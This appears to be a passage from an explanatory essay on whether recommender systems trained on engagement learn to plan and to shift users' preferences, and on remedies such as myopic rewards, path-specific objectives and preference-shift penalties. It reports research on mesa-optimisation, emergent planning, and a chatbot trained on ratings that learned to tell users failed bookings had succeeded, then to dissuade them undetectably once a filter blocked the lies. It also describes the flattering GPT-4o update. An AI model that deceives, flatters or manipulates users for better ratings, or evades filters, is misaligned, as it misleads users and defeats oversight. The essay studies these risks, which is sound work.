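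It is unclear how much of Gemini's general knowledge PLUM retains. After the intermediate stage of training, the model could still write ordinary text, and the researchers tracked how far its general language skills declined. The final training then taught it to produce video codes. A model with 900 million active parameters also has far less capacity to represent psychology than GPT-4.1, which simulates the user in RecoWorld. For now, the simulator contains a much more detailed model of psychology than the recommender does. But a recommender trained in such a simulator could learn strategies that rely on the simulator's knowledge of people, without being able to explain them.

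### What clicks leave out

Even a perfect forecast of someone's clicks may not reveal what they want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps and must decide whether to refill it. The guest may love crisps, or may be hoping that somebody will take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would almost certainly be right.

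In one model, a user has two minds: an impulsive "system 1", which reacts only to the item on the screen, and a reflective "system 2", which looks ahead and whose preferences count as what the person really wants. Each item appeals to system 1 with probability p, and when it does, the person moves straight on to the next item without deciding anything. Otherwise system 2 chooses whether to stay. After each item, system 2 still wants more with probability q. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it.

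On average, the person then gets through 1/(1−q) items that they want and p/(1−p) that they don't. Suppose q is 0.8, each wanted item is worth 2 to the person, and the time each item takes would be worth 1 elsewhere.

| p | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Net benefit to the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 14 | −4 |

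As p rises from 0 to 0.8, sessions get longer and the person gets less out of them. Better content could also produce nine-item sessions by making the person want nine items, but the net benefit would then be 9 instead of 1. The platform sees the same session length in both cases. When p reaches 0.9, the person's reflective mind expects a loss and stays away, so engagement drops to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues connect this drop with heavy users who suddenly delete their accounts.

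The platform in this model aims to make people happy, but goes wrong because it assumes that what people do shows what they prefer. A recommender trained on clicks has the same problem. It might represent the difference between a pleasure and a compulsion if that improved its forecasts, but its training doesn't indicate which is worth promoting.

The argument is strongest for behaviour within a session. Whether people come back depends on the reflective mind, so return visits provide some of the missing information, as would survey answers. A recommender with a long enough horizon would therefore have a reason to avoid driving people away. But it would have no reason to keep sessions much shorter than the longest that people will still come back for, and in the table, people gain almost nothing from a session of that length.

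Gorman and Armstrong (2022) argue in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* that a system that has learned people's irrationalities can get their attention without giving them anything in return, whereas one that has learned only what they value has to offer them something for it.

They illustrate this with a toy recommender that chooses one of 1,000 videos a day for a user. Five features of each video concern the user's real preferences, such as genre, and five concern irrational hooks, such as cliff-hangers. The user watches to the end with probability e^(−a−b), where a is the squared distance between the first five features and the user's preferences, and b is the squared distance between the hooks and the user's weaknesses. Watching is worth 10 − 100a to the user, and doing something else is worth 0.

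For example, one video suits the user well (a = 0.05) but has the wrong hooks (b = 0.9). The user finishes it 39% of the time and gains 5 from watching. Another video suits the user less well (a = 0.15) but exploits their weaknesses (b = 0.1). The user finishes it 78% of the time and loses 5. A recommender that maximises completed videos picks the second video.

With full information about the user, the simulated recommender had about 77% of its videos watched to the end, and the user's average reward was about −2.4. When a recommender always chose the video the user would most enjoy, only 46% were watched to the end, but the average reward was about +3. Other recommenders started with knowledge of only the user's preferences, only their weaknesses, or neither. As these learned from what the user watched, the user's average reward moved towards −2.4 in all three cases. Withholding knowledge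 of people's weaknesses from a recommender therefore protects them only until it has collected enough data.

The sizes of these effects depend on the set-up, which makes hooks exactly as powerful as preferences and gives them no value, whereas many people enjoy real cliff-hangers. But the recommender is only a bandit trying to get today's video watched, and it doesn't need to plan ahead or recognise a weakness. Kleinberg and colleagues show that clicks can't separate a craving from a preference, and the distinction makes no difference to a system that maximises clicks.

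### Does training reward a model of society?

A recommender predicts individuals better if it knows something about society, such as that an election is coming, that a song is spreading among teenagers or that fans of one team dislike another. Systems that train on the last few days of data learn such trends as they appear. This knowledge is about what people are already doing. To change society on purpose, a recommender would have to estimate how one recommendation affects everyone else, and ordinary training gives it almost no reward for doing so.

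Suppose a recommender shows a video to a journalist, who writes an article about it, and the article leads a million other people to spend one extra second each on the platform. The recommendation has produced about 278 hours of extra viewing. But SlateQ, Kuaishou's retention system and Pinterest's labels all credit a recommendation only with what the same person does later, so they would count the journalist's own viewing and would not attribute the 278 hours to the recommendation.

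More data wouldn't solve this. To estimate the effect of a recommendation, a system compares people who received it with similar people who didn't. An article that polarises a whole country affects both groups, so the comparison misses that effect. A/B tests miss it for the same reason. A company could compare whole countries, or the months before and after a launch, but it would have a few dozen noisy comparisons instead of billions. This supports John Maxwell's doubt that a recommender would discover that polarising a whole country increases viewing.

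A recommender can still change society without being rewarded for it, for example when politicians imitate the hostile posts it promotes and users become angrier. It then adapts to each of these users individually, without needing to represent the feedback loop.

Engineers could reward social effects deliberately, and some already do on a modest scale. According to *OneRec Technical Report*, Kuaishou has hundreds of goals that concern users, creators and the platform as a whole, and its system can reward the health of the video community or exposure for new videos. Such goals still depend on someone choosing what to measure.

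Simulation could go further. Liu and colleagues at Meta outline a version of RecoWorld in which each simulated user's next state depends on their present state, what their neighbours share with them and the surrounding environment, which in turn responds to what all the users do. They propose letting creators test posts, including controversial ones, and follow the predicted reactions for up to a week. One could also run the same simulated society twice, with and without a particular recommendation, and add up the difference across all users. A recommender trained there on the whole group's engagement would get credit for the journalist's million readers. It would learn about real societies only to the extent that the simulation is accurate.

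## Whether training can produce planning that nobody designed

A recommender with an accurate model of its users might still choose each video without planning. Suppose it keeps showing people the first episode of a long series, although other videos would get more clicks today. It could do this for quite different reasons:

- In training, first episodes led to more viewing later, so the system's estimate of their value rose. The agent that Kasirzadeh and Evans trained works this way.
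- Before choosing, the system works out what the viewer would probably do after several possible sequences of videos, and compares the results. This is planning.
- The system plans towards a goal of its own. For example, it might aim for long sessions because these usually brought reward in training, and go on lengthening sessions even when that drives viewers away.

An observer who sees only the recommendations can't tell these apart. VK's music recommender does plan, but engineers built the planner. Finding out whether training alone could produce one means looking inside neural networks, and most of the evidence comes from game-playing systems and language models.

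### The theory of learned optimisation

The standard account, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A system can get good results without being an optimiser. For example, a bottle cap is very good at keeping water in a bottle, but the person who designed it did the searching, not the cap itself.

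Training is an optimiser, because it searches for network weights that score well. The network it finds may sometimes be an optimiser too, which Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimiser. They compare this to evolution, which selected for reproduction and produced human brains that can plan. People use this ability to pursue their own goals, and some plan not to have children.

A learned goal can differ from the intended one without anyone noticing during training. Suppose an agent gets a reward for reaching a door, and every door in its training mazes is red. It might learn to look for doors or for red things, and would score equally well either way. The difference would appear only in a maze with blue doors and other red objects.

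Why would training produce a network that searches, rather than one with a large stock of good habits? Hubinger and colleagues' main argument is about variety. Training can apply only a limited amount of optimisation, P. It can use part of this, f(x), to build a network that does an amount x of searching each time it runs, and the rest to tune the network's habits. If there are N situations that each require completely different behaviour, the tuning has to be divided among them, but the network can devote its whole search to the situation it is in. The total optimisation that each situation receives is

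(P − f(x))/N + x

and training should favour the x that makes this largest. Suppose P is 10,000 and f(x) is x². The best x is then N/2. With two situations, searching raises the total only from 5,000 to 5,000.5. With 100 situations, it raises the total from 100 to 125.

N is the number of situations that need *completely* different behaviour. A platform has billions of viewers, but N may be much smaller because viewers resemble one another, which is why collaborative filtering works.

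Several other conditions make a learned optimiser more likely. Training tends to favour simple solutions, and a general method for solving mazes can be simpler than a list of every turn. The network also needs enough capacity to carry out a search, and the ability to store intermediate results helps. Predicting people's behaviour may also contribute, because a system that predicts how people plan could reuse the same computations to make its own plans.

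Pressure to answer quickly makes search less likely to develop, because applying learned habits takes less time. Training must also be able to reach search in small steps, so a partly formed search process usually has to be useful already for training to develop the rest.

Hubinger and colleagues expected learned optimisers to appear mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. But Guez and colleagues introduced a network design that same year, and later researchers found that it can learn to plan.

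### A box-pushing agent that plans

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a small grid onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so a single bad push can make a level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to play it, using a design from Guez and colleagues. The agent received 10 points for solving a level, 1 for pushing a box onto a target and −1 for pushing one off, and lost 0.01 with every move. The discount factor was 0.97 per move, which gives a horizon of roughly 33 moves. The network has a memory and does three rounds of computation before each move, but nobody gave it a planner or a model of the game. After 250 million moves of training, it solved 97% of new levels.

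To look for plans, the researchers trained probes on the network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would step there later, and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off the square, and which way. Both did far better than probes given only the board. The predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn on the board, and often covered the whole level within the first few moves.

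These routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they met. In many examples, the network first planned to push two boxes to the same target, or to push a box down a corridor where the agent couldn't get behind it, and then found another route. When the researchers made the agent stand still for the first five moves, its plans became more accurate and it solved more levels.

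Bush and colleagues tested whether the network used these plans by changing them. They built levels with a short route and a long one, then altered the network's activity so that it represented the short route as one the agent would never take and the start of the long route as part of the agent's path. The agent took the long route in 90–99% of trials, depending on which layer they altered. When they did the same with routes for boxes, the agent pushed the box the long way in 56–81% of trials. Random changes of similar size had the same effect in about a third of trials at most.

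*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains part of the mechanism in another network of this design. Some groups of units accurately predict moves up to about ten steps ahead, and others predict later moves, up to the end of the level. Connections between the units extend a route one square at a time, so they encode part of what each move does. If the route meets an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, so another route can replace it. When the researchers made these connections 1.4 times as strong, a network trained on 10-by-10 boards could solve a 40-by-40 level.

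This is planning in the full sense, and in a long level it extends dozens of moves ahead. The evidence that the network has a goal of its own is weaker. Bush and colleagues gave it levels with no player, where it couldn't affect anything. It still formed routes from boxes to targets, although it sometimes lost them later. Its search therefore seems to aim at connecting boxes with targets rather than at earning points. In ordinary levels the two coincide, as doors and red things did in the maze.

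The design also makes planning unusually easy to learn because the network's internal layout matches the board square by square. Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in another type of network that played Sokoban, and preliminary evidence in a small version of Pac-Man. They say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Looking ahead in chess

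Hubinger and colleagues suggested that an ordinary trained network would probably have to learn something like a search of its own to play chess well. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, including Stuart Russell, looked for such a search inside Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program. The full program explicitly searches through possible moves. The researchers left this search out and studied only the network that proposes moves, which plays very strongly even when it processes each position just once.

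The researchers chose 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a smaller version of it didn't. In each, the player moves, the opponent replies, and the player moves again. The researchers replaced the network's activity on one square with its activity on the same square of a slightly altered board. Doing this on the square where the player's second move would land typically hurt the network's choice of first move by the equivalent of the right move's probability falling from 50% to 13%. Among the other squares, excluding the altered one and the one where the first move lands, the most sensitive had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to only about 37%.

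The network contains about 1.5 million numbers that control how information moves between squares. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, deleting a single one that let information pass from the square of the player's second move back to the square of the first was enough to reduce the right move's probability from, say, 50% to 18%. A probe could also read the player's second move from the network's activity with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for an untrained copy.

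Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether the network compares different lines of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that it does, and that it processes positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly with the position. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, have since broken the computation down further and also report that the network reasons in parallel.

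The Leela network, however, learned from games in which an earlier version of Leela used explicit search, so training transferred some of an existing planner's ability to the network. The Sokoban agent had no planner to learn from. A network can also look ahead without acting on the result. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that learned habits can override look-ahead in Leela.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

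Language models first learn to predict the next word, which seems as short-sighted as predicting the next click. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. They expected it to improvise until the last word and then find a rhyme. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that they had set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead.

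In the researchers' main example, the first line of a poem ends with "grab it" and the model ends the second with "rabbit". The researchers looked for features, which are patterns of activity that stand for concepts, and found that those for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They also inserted the features for "rabbit" and "green" while the model was writing 25 other poems, and it ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. The plan reaches only one short line ahead, and the researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

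Such planning appears to be patchy in language models. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) say a model is planning only if its representation of a later word causes it to write both that word and the words leading up to it. Their simplest test is whether a model writes "an" because it is about to write "accountant". Among the Qwen-3 models they tested, only those with at least 14 billion parameters did this consistently. When writing couplets, the models often identified a rhyme early but hardly ever chose the preceding words to lead up to it.

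Evidence about other models conflicts. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could read the coming rhyme from the activity of models in three families, but only Gemma-3-27B used this information when writing. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of planning across 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters.

Probe results are hard to interpret. *Before the Choice* (2026) points out that a probe may find possible futures in a model because the model computed them, because the model represents general facts about the situation, or because the probe itself learned to compute them.

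### Would recommendation reward the same thing?

Planning helps much more in Sokoban than in recommendation. With one bad push, the agent can lose the whole level and 10 points. A recommender that picks a bad video loses a few minutes of watching, and can usually recover with the next one. Even in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, steering users gained only about 0.6 of a click per user. Stored estimates were enough to get that gain, so training didn't have to produce a planner.

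The reward in recommendation is also far noisier than in Sokoban, where the same moves always earn the same points. Two people with identical histories may react differently to the same videos. Suppose a sequence of ten videos raises the chance that someone returns tomorrow from 50% to 50.5%. To detect this reliably, a platform would need about 157,000 people who had seen the sequence and as many who hadn't. It could test one sequence this way but not all of them, because even with only 100 kinds of video there are 100 billion billion sequences of ten. Training would have to find rules that work across many sequences.

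Training can produce rules for planning only if they are useful before they are complete. Looking a couple of videos ahead probably meets this condition. If a third cooking video in a row bores people, a recommender that predicts this gets more viewing within minutes, and training could then gradually extend how far it looks ahead. A plan to change someone's tastes over six months is much harder to learn this way, unless its early steps also raise engagement.

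Learning from real viewers is also slower. A computer can play through a Sokoban level, which lasts at most 120 moves, as fast as it can do the calculations, but a recommender has to wait for real viewers to return. Simulated viewers remove the wait, so Pinterest's RecoMind and Meta's proposed RecoWorld are closer to Sokoban in this respect than systems that learn from live traffic.

Capacity and computing time no longer look like strong barriers to planning. Recommenders must answer while the user waits, which favours habits over search, but Leela's chess network can look several moves ahead in one quick pass through 15 layers, without any record of earlier positions. Its 109 million parameters are far fewer than those of YouTube's PLUM or Kuaishou's largest OneRec model. The language-model results give less support for planning in recommenders, since the Qwen-3 models that planned consistently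 were several times larger than PLUM or OneRec.

PLUM and OneRec are trained much like language models, but on viewing histories instead of text. A language model predicts poems better if it anticipates the rhyme, because poets often choose a rhyme before they write the line that leads to it. Viewing histories contain fewer such plans, because people seldom watch one video in order to reach a later one, except in a course or a series. A recommender that learned to anticipate these plans would be predicting what the viewer intends to do, not making its own plan to increase engagement.

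The systems described earlier each meet some of the conditions for learning that second kind of plan:

| Recommender | How far ahead the reward reaches | What it chooses | What it learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube's SlateQ test | Later visits, up to an undisclosed limit | Videos | Real visits |
| Kuaishou's retention system | About 20 sessions | Eight ranking weights | Real sessions |
| Pinterest's RecoMind | The rest of the session | Videos | A simulated viewer |
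| OneRec and PLUM | Responses to the video itself | Videos | Real responses, plus predicted ones for OneRec |
| VK's music recommender | About ten tracks | Tracks, using a built-in planner | Recorded listening |

No system in the table is known to combine a horizon of weeks, a free choice of videos and a large network. A company could combine them by training a model like PLUM on return visits, with simulated viewers to speed up learning. A/B tests could also favour a system that gives up immediate reward for more reward later, though much more weakly than population-based training did in simulations.

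### Chatbots trained on approval

Chatbots already combine a capable model with training on people's reactions. The closest test of what this combination can produce is a set of experiments by Williams and colleagues, in which a chatbot learned to give bad advice to the 2% of simulated users who rewarded it. The experiments used about 128,000 opening situations in 28 kinds of conversation, and other language models played the users.

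In one setting, a user asks the chatbot to book something such as a flight, but the booking tool fails. The user can't see the failure and tends to give a bad rating if the chatbot mentions it. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it instead asked whether the trip was a good idea, given the weather.

The researchers tried to prevent such behaviour by using another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies about bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of booking instead, which is harder to detect. Adding ordinary safety examples didn't help much either, even when they made up three-quarters of the data. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often showed no change after the harmful training. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the tests showed no difference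 from the original model.

The chatbot may not have been planning when it talked someone out of a trip, even though doing so could avoid a bad rating. It could have produced such replies by chance at first, and training could have reinforced them because they got better ratings. The conversations in the main experiments lasted only one or two exchanges, and the researchers didn't examine the model's internal activity for plans.

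Williams and colleagues also asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before it replied. The model nearly always defended its harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often endorsed manipulating or deceiving the user for the user's own good. This reasoning could suggest a strategy, but it doesn't suggest that the model valued high ratings for their own sake. However, the training hadn't included written reasoning, and such text doesn't always reflect how a model reaches its answer.

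The same kinds of harm appeared when the researchers trained Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so the harms don't depend on one model. The larger uncertainty is whether real people would rate replies as the simulated users did. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority doing so would be enough for training to produce these harms.

Ratings from real users have contributed to a milder problem. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because it had become too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, had weakened the training signal that kept flattery in check. Flattery can earn a good rating straight away, so the chatbot could learn it without planning over many conversations, and OpenAI's explanation didn't involve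 any such planning.

To reward planning on that scale, a company would have to train on a much later outcome, such as whether the person still uses the chatbot next month. Training would also have to be more stable over long conversations than it was for Williams and colleagues.

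## Whether designers can remove the incentive to influence users

The simplest remedy is to make the recommender's reward myopic, as one sceptic in the Tournesol thread suggested for builders who worried about planning. Researchers have also proposed ways to keep a long horizon while changing what counts as reward, but they have tried these only on simulated users. Platforms have mostly turned instead to asking people what they want.

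### Keeping the recommender short-sighted

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) finds that a shorter horizon, meaning that training counts rewards over fewer steps, can reduce some incentives to influence people and create others. It rules out methods of persuasion that take more steps than the horizon. It can also leave out later rewards that would outweigh an early penalty for influencing someone. In the paper's example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a conspiracy theorist. The recommender gets −100 for showing him the first one and 100 for each one after that, so it gains by converting Bob only if training counts at least three steps.

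But a short horizon also leaves out later harms. Clickbait gets immediate clicks but makes people trust later recommendations less. A recommender optimised only for immediate clicks will always choose clickbait, and optimising over a longer period will lead it to avoid clickbait. This was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

Long horizons have a more general problem. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of cases, influence that permanently raises the average reward per step always becomes worthwhile over a long enough horizon, because the gain keeps accumulating and eventually exceeds the one-time loss of reward from exerting the influence.

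Making a recommender myopic also reduces engagement, as YouTube's SlateQ test showed. Even if the recommender is myopic, A/B tests may still select for its effects on users' later behaviour.

### Training as if influence did not count

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) aims to remove only the incentive to influence people, while keeping the long horizon. The paper calls part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it, as with someone's political beliefs. Training gives the agent no credit for any reward it gains by changing the delicate part.

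They illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but somebody is standing on the path, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes. Under a path-specific objective, training calculates the reward for each action as if the person were still on the path. Pushing then gains nothing, so the agent goes the long way round. But if the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way. It doesn't try to keep the person on the path, whereas an agent penalised for every change might.

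For a recommender, the delicate part is the user's tastes. Training has to estimate how much engagement the recommendations would have got if they had not affected those tastes. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three substitutes for the user's actual tastes:

- the tastes the user would have developed under a trusted policy, such as random recommendations
- the tastes predicted by a rule about how people usually change
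- the tastes the user has now, held fixed

They tried all three in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, where an outer loop copies the most accurate recommenders. They changed the score this loop uses so that a recommender no longer gained by making readers' interests more predictable. It could still gain by making readers more loyal, since attracting people through good service seems fine. Over 100 runs, all three versions slowed the drift in readers' interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and they added less than 15% to the training time. Context swapping slowed the drift at first but increased it later.

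None of the versions stopped the drift. Under the simulation's rules, even random recommendations changed readers a little, and an accurate recommender changed them more because it showed the same topics more often. Removing the incentive therefore protects people only if their tastes are what Farquhar and colleagues call "stable", meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm. They think political preferences may be fairly stable, because such preferences already withstand pressure from many sides. But they describe a case in which the content that most interests someone happens to radicalise them.

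Removing the incentive is also difficult in practice. After someone has watched a hundred cookery videos, the platform can record how they respond to the next one, but not how they would have responded with their earlier tastes. Farquhar and colleagues accept that experiments alone can't measure these effects beyond a single step. To estimate them, a platform would need further assumptions or a simulation of how its recommendations change people.

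### Rewards from a frozen model of the user

Holding users' tastes fixed in the reward needs the least modelling. The company trains a model of what a person likes, freezes it, and rewards the recommender for the engagement that the model predicts instead of the person's actual clicks.

Scoring plans with a frozen model would remove the incentive to polarise the strong-left user in the simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans. In the simplified example, showing ten right-wing items before 20 left-wing ones raised the total from 12 clicks to 16. A frozen model would keep predicting a 40% chance of a click on each left-wing item, so it would give the polarising plan only 9 clicks (1 from the right-wing items and 8 from the left-wing ones), fewer than the 12 expected without polarisation.

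Kasirzadeh and Evans looked for remedies in research on reward tampering, where an agent interferes with its own reward function. This remedy was the only one they thought might apply to recommender systems. The others assume that what the agent might tamper with doesn't affect what it observes next. But a user's opinions affect their next click, and a recommender that couldn't observe clicks would have nothing to learn from.

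They object that the frozen model goes out of date. If someone became interested in politics of their own accord and started clicking on the occasional political article, the recommender would still show them very few. The company could update the model, but the new version would also reflect any changes in the person that the recommender had caused. To separate the two kinds of change, the company would have to know how the person would have changed without the recommender, which Kasirzadeh and Evans consider an unsolved problem.

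Freezing also assumes that people's starting preferences deserve protection. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the company learns his tastes, the recommender scores best by keeping him one, and by drawing him back if he loses interest. Carroll and colleagues point out that retraining the model may not help, because Bob will confirm that he likes conspiracy theories.

### Testing a recommender on a model of its users

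Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, try to estimate how people's preferences would have changed without the recommender's influence. Their method uses ordinary logs of what the system offered and what each person chose. These logs don't record preferences directly, so a neural network estimates a user's current preferences from their history. A formula chosen in advance converts these estimates into predicted choices, and training adjusts the network until the predictions match what people actually chose.

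The company can then test a new recommender before releasing it. Starting from a real user's history, the new recommender offers some items, and the network simulates the user's choice. The company adds the items and the choice to the history and repeats the process. Many such runs show how the tastes of a whole population would change.

Designers must still decide which changes are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues pick a few changes that they somewhat trust, which they call "safe shifts", instead of trying to define good ones. They then flag any recommender that departs from these shifts. One safe shift is no change at all. Another is the "natural" shift, which they approximate by how tastes would develop under random recommendations. They measure the departure by estimating how much the user would have liked the chosen items with their initial or natural preferences. A recommender that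 turned someone into a keen viewer of conspiracy videos would score well on engagement and badly on both measures.

The penalised recommender maximises the sum of all three scores. Carroll and colleagues tested it on simulated users whose tastes are directions on a circle. All the users' tastes started near 130 degrees. Users choose less randomly when their tastes are around 80 or 270 degrees, so a recommender can get more engagement by shifting their tastes there.

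| Score | Myopic | Reinforcement learning | Myopic, penalised | Reinforcement learning, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Same items, judged by initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Same items, judged by natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Combined score | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

On the combined score, ordinary reinforcement learning did 35% worse than the myopic recommender, which did 40% worse than penalised reinforcement learning. The penalised system was trained to maximise this score, so its lead is expected. On engagement alone, ordinary reinforcement learning beat the myopic recommender by 31%, and adding the penalty reduced reinforcement learning's engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company that treats a 0.5% gain as a success would probably consider it large. However,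 the penalised myopic recommender beat the ordinary one on every score, including engagement.

The myopic recommender also shifted users' tastes in the same direction as reinforcement learning, but less far. In this simulation, users adapt their tastes partly to what they expect to see, because it is convenient to like what is on offer. When the myopic recommender shows them whatever gets engagement now, they come to expect more of it and their tastes shift towards it. Under random recommendations, tastes stayed more spread out and drifted in the opposite direction.

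These recommenders trained directly on the simulated users. Carroll and colleagues also trained recommenders on the learned model, as a real company would have to. The penalised recommender had a combined score of 15.52 when tested on the original simulated users, and the unpenalised one scored 3.36. The learned model ranked them correctly. However, it estimated the unpenalised recommender's score at 7.17, more than twice the true figure, so a company with a pass mark of 6 would have released it.

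The protective method thus requires a model of how recommendations change people, and a recommender can use the same model to learn to steer them, as the one that scored 3.36 did. Judged by users' initial preferences, that recommender scored −1.24, even worse than the −0.08 of the recommender trained on the users themselves. The protective and manipulative systems differed only by two extra terms in the objective.

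Carroll and colleagues chose their set-up so that reinforcement learning would act on the incentive to influence users, and they expect real people to change in more complicated ways. Random recommendations are also an odd stand-in for life without a recommender. Someone shown random videos from all of YouTube would mostly see things that didn't interest them, often in languages they don't speak, and would soon leave.

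### Which version of the person should count

Even a company that knew exactly how its users would change would have to decide which of their preferences to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues (2024) give the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to ignore that instruction and order some. They compare eight possible objectives and find a fault in each.

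| What the system maximises | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Reward judged by the person's preferences at each moment | It can pay to change the person |
| Reward judged by their final preferences | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Reward judged by their initial preferences | It can lock people in |
| Reward judged by the preferences they would have had without the system | It can't help people improve on those preferences |
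| Reward at each moment, with no influence on preferences allowed | It may leave the system almost nothing to do |
| The immediate response only | It still allows clickbait |
| Reward judged by one set of preferences that the designers consider right | Somebody has to choose them |
| Only what every possible version of the person would prefer to having no system | Often nothing qualifies |

Recommenders that use reinforcement learning generally judge outcomes by what the user wants at that moment, since that is what a click reflects. Judging by the user's initial preferences doesn't always prevent influence either. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial preferences would push him to become a poet and to remain one.

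The last objective, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, is the safest. But Bob would judge every conspiracy video differently before and after his conversion, so the system is not allowed to show him any. Carroll and colleagues suspect that no objective is right in every case, but they remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without having solved this problem.

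### Asking people what they want

Platforms have made more use of surveys. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues, as Kleinberg and colleagues do, that clicks reflect quick reactions more than considered preferences, which asking users directly may reveal.

*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Kuaishou has put into production. On about 0.5% of views, the app asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" below the video. People respond less than 2% of the time, so fewer than one view in 10,000 yields an answer. To keep the far more numerous clicks and watch times from outweighing these answers, a small separate part of the network learns from them, and the main ranking model is then trained to match that part's output more closely. In a seven-day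 test in two settings, the measure of satisfied answers rose by 0.9% and 0.5%, and watch time rose by about 0.5% in both.

Facebook asks some viewers of Reels, its short videos, to rate from 1 to 5 how well a video matches their interests. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that the company's earlier rules were right only 48% of the time when they classed a video as a good match, while a model trained on the survey answers was right 63% of the time. The ranking formula now uses this model's prediction as one of its inputs. In tests on more than 10 million people, high ratings rose by 5.4% and engagement by 5.2%.

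So using these surveys did not reduce engagement for either company. But we can't tell from the tests what either company would do if raising satisfaction lowered engagement. The surveys also don't remove the incentive to change people. Viewers answer according to their current tastes, so someone who has grown keen on angry political videos because of the feed may honestly say that they are satisfied. A recommender trained on such answers over a long horizon could still gain by making people easier to please.

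Meta has also begun to let users correct the interests it infers about them. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system on Instagram and Facebook that lists these interests in plain language. A user might delete reality TV and add painting, and these edits override the system's later guesses until the user changes them. Users rated about 88.5% of the listed interests as accurate. When they rejected one, the most common reason, in 41% of cases, was that they had watched such content without being interested in it.

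The edits affect what people see. On the day Instagram users added interests, they received a matching video for about 80% of those interests on average. Switching off the parts of the system that act on these requests cut same-day delivery by 33.5 percentage points. People liked 11.6% of the recommendations that matched their stated interests and 9.9% of the others, but spent 10% less time on each matching video. The comparison wasn't randomised, so the kinds of video may explain some of the difference. Still, it suggests that giving people what they ask for could reduce a platform's watch time.

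Letting people edit a list of their interests partly answers Kasirzadeh and Evans's objection to frozen models, because people can say when their interests have changed. But they may not know whether the recommender caused the change. The rest of the ranking system also stays in place, and on Instagram that system still learns from how people respond.

No major platform is publicly known to train its recommender with a path-specific objective, a frozen preference model or a penalty on preference shifts.

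### What the law limits

Current laws mostly let companies choose what their recommenders optimise. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks from their recommenders and to offer a version that isn't based on profiling, but it doesn't forbid them from training the ordinary feed for engagement. China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since 2022, go further by prohibiting models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending, but they don't ban engagement as a training goal either.

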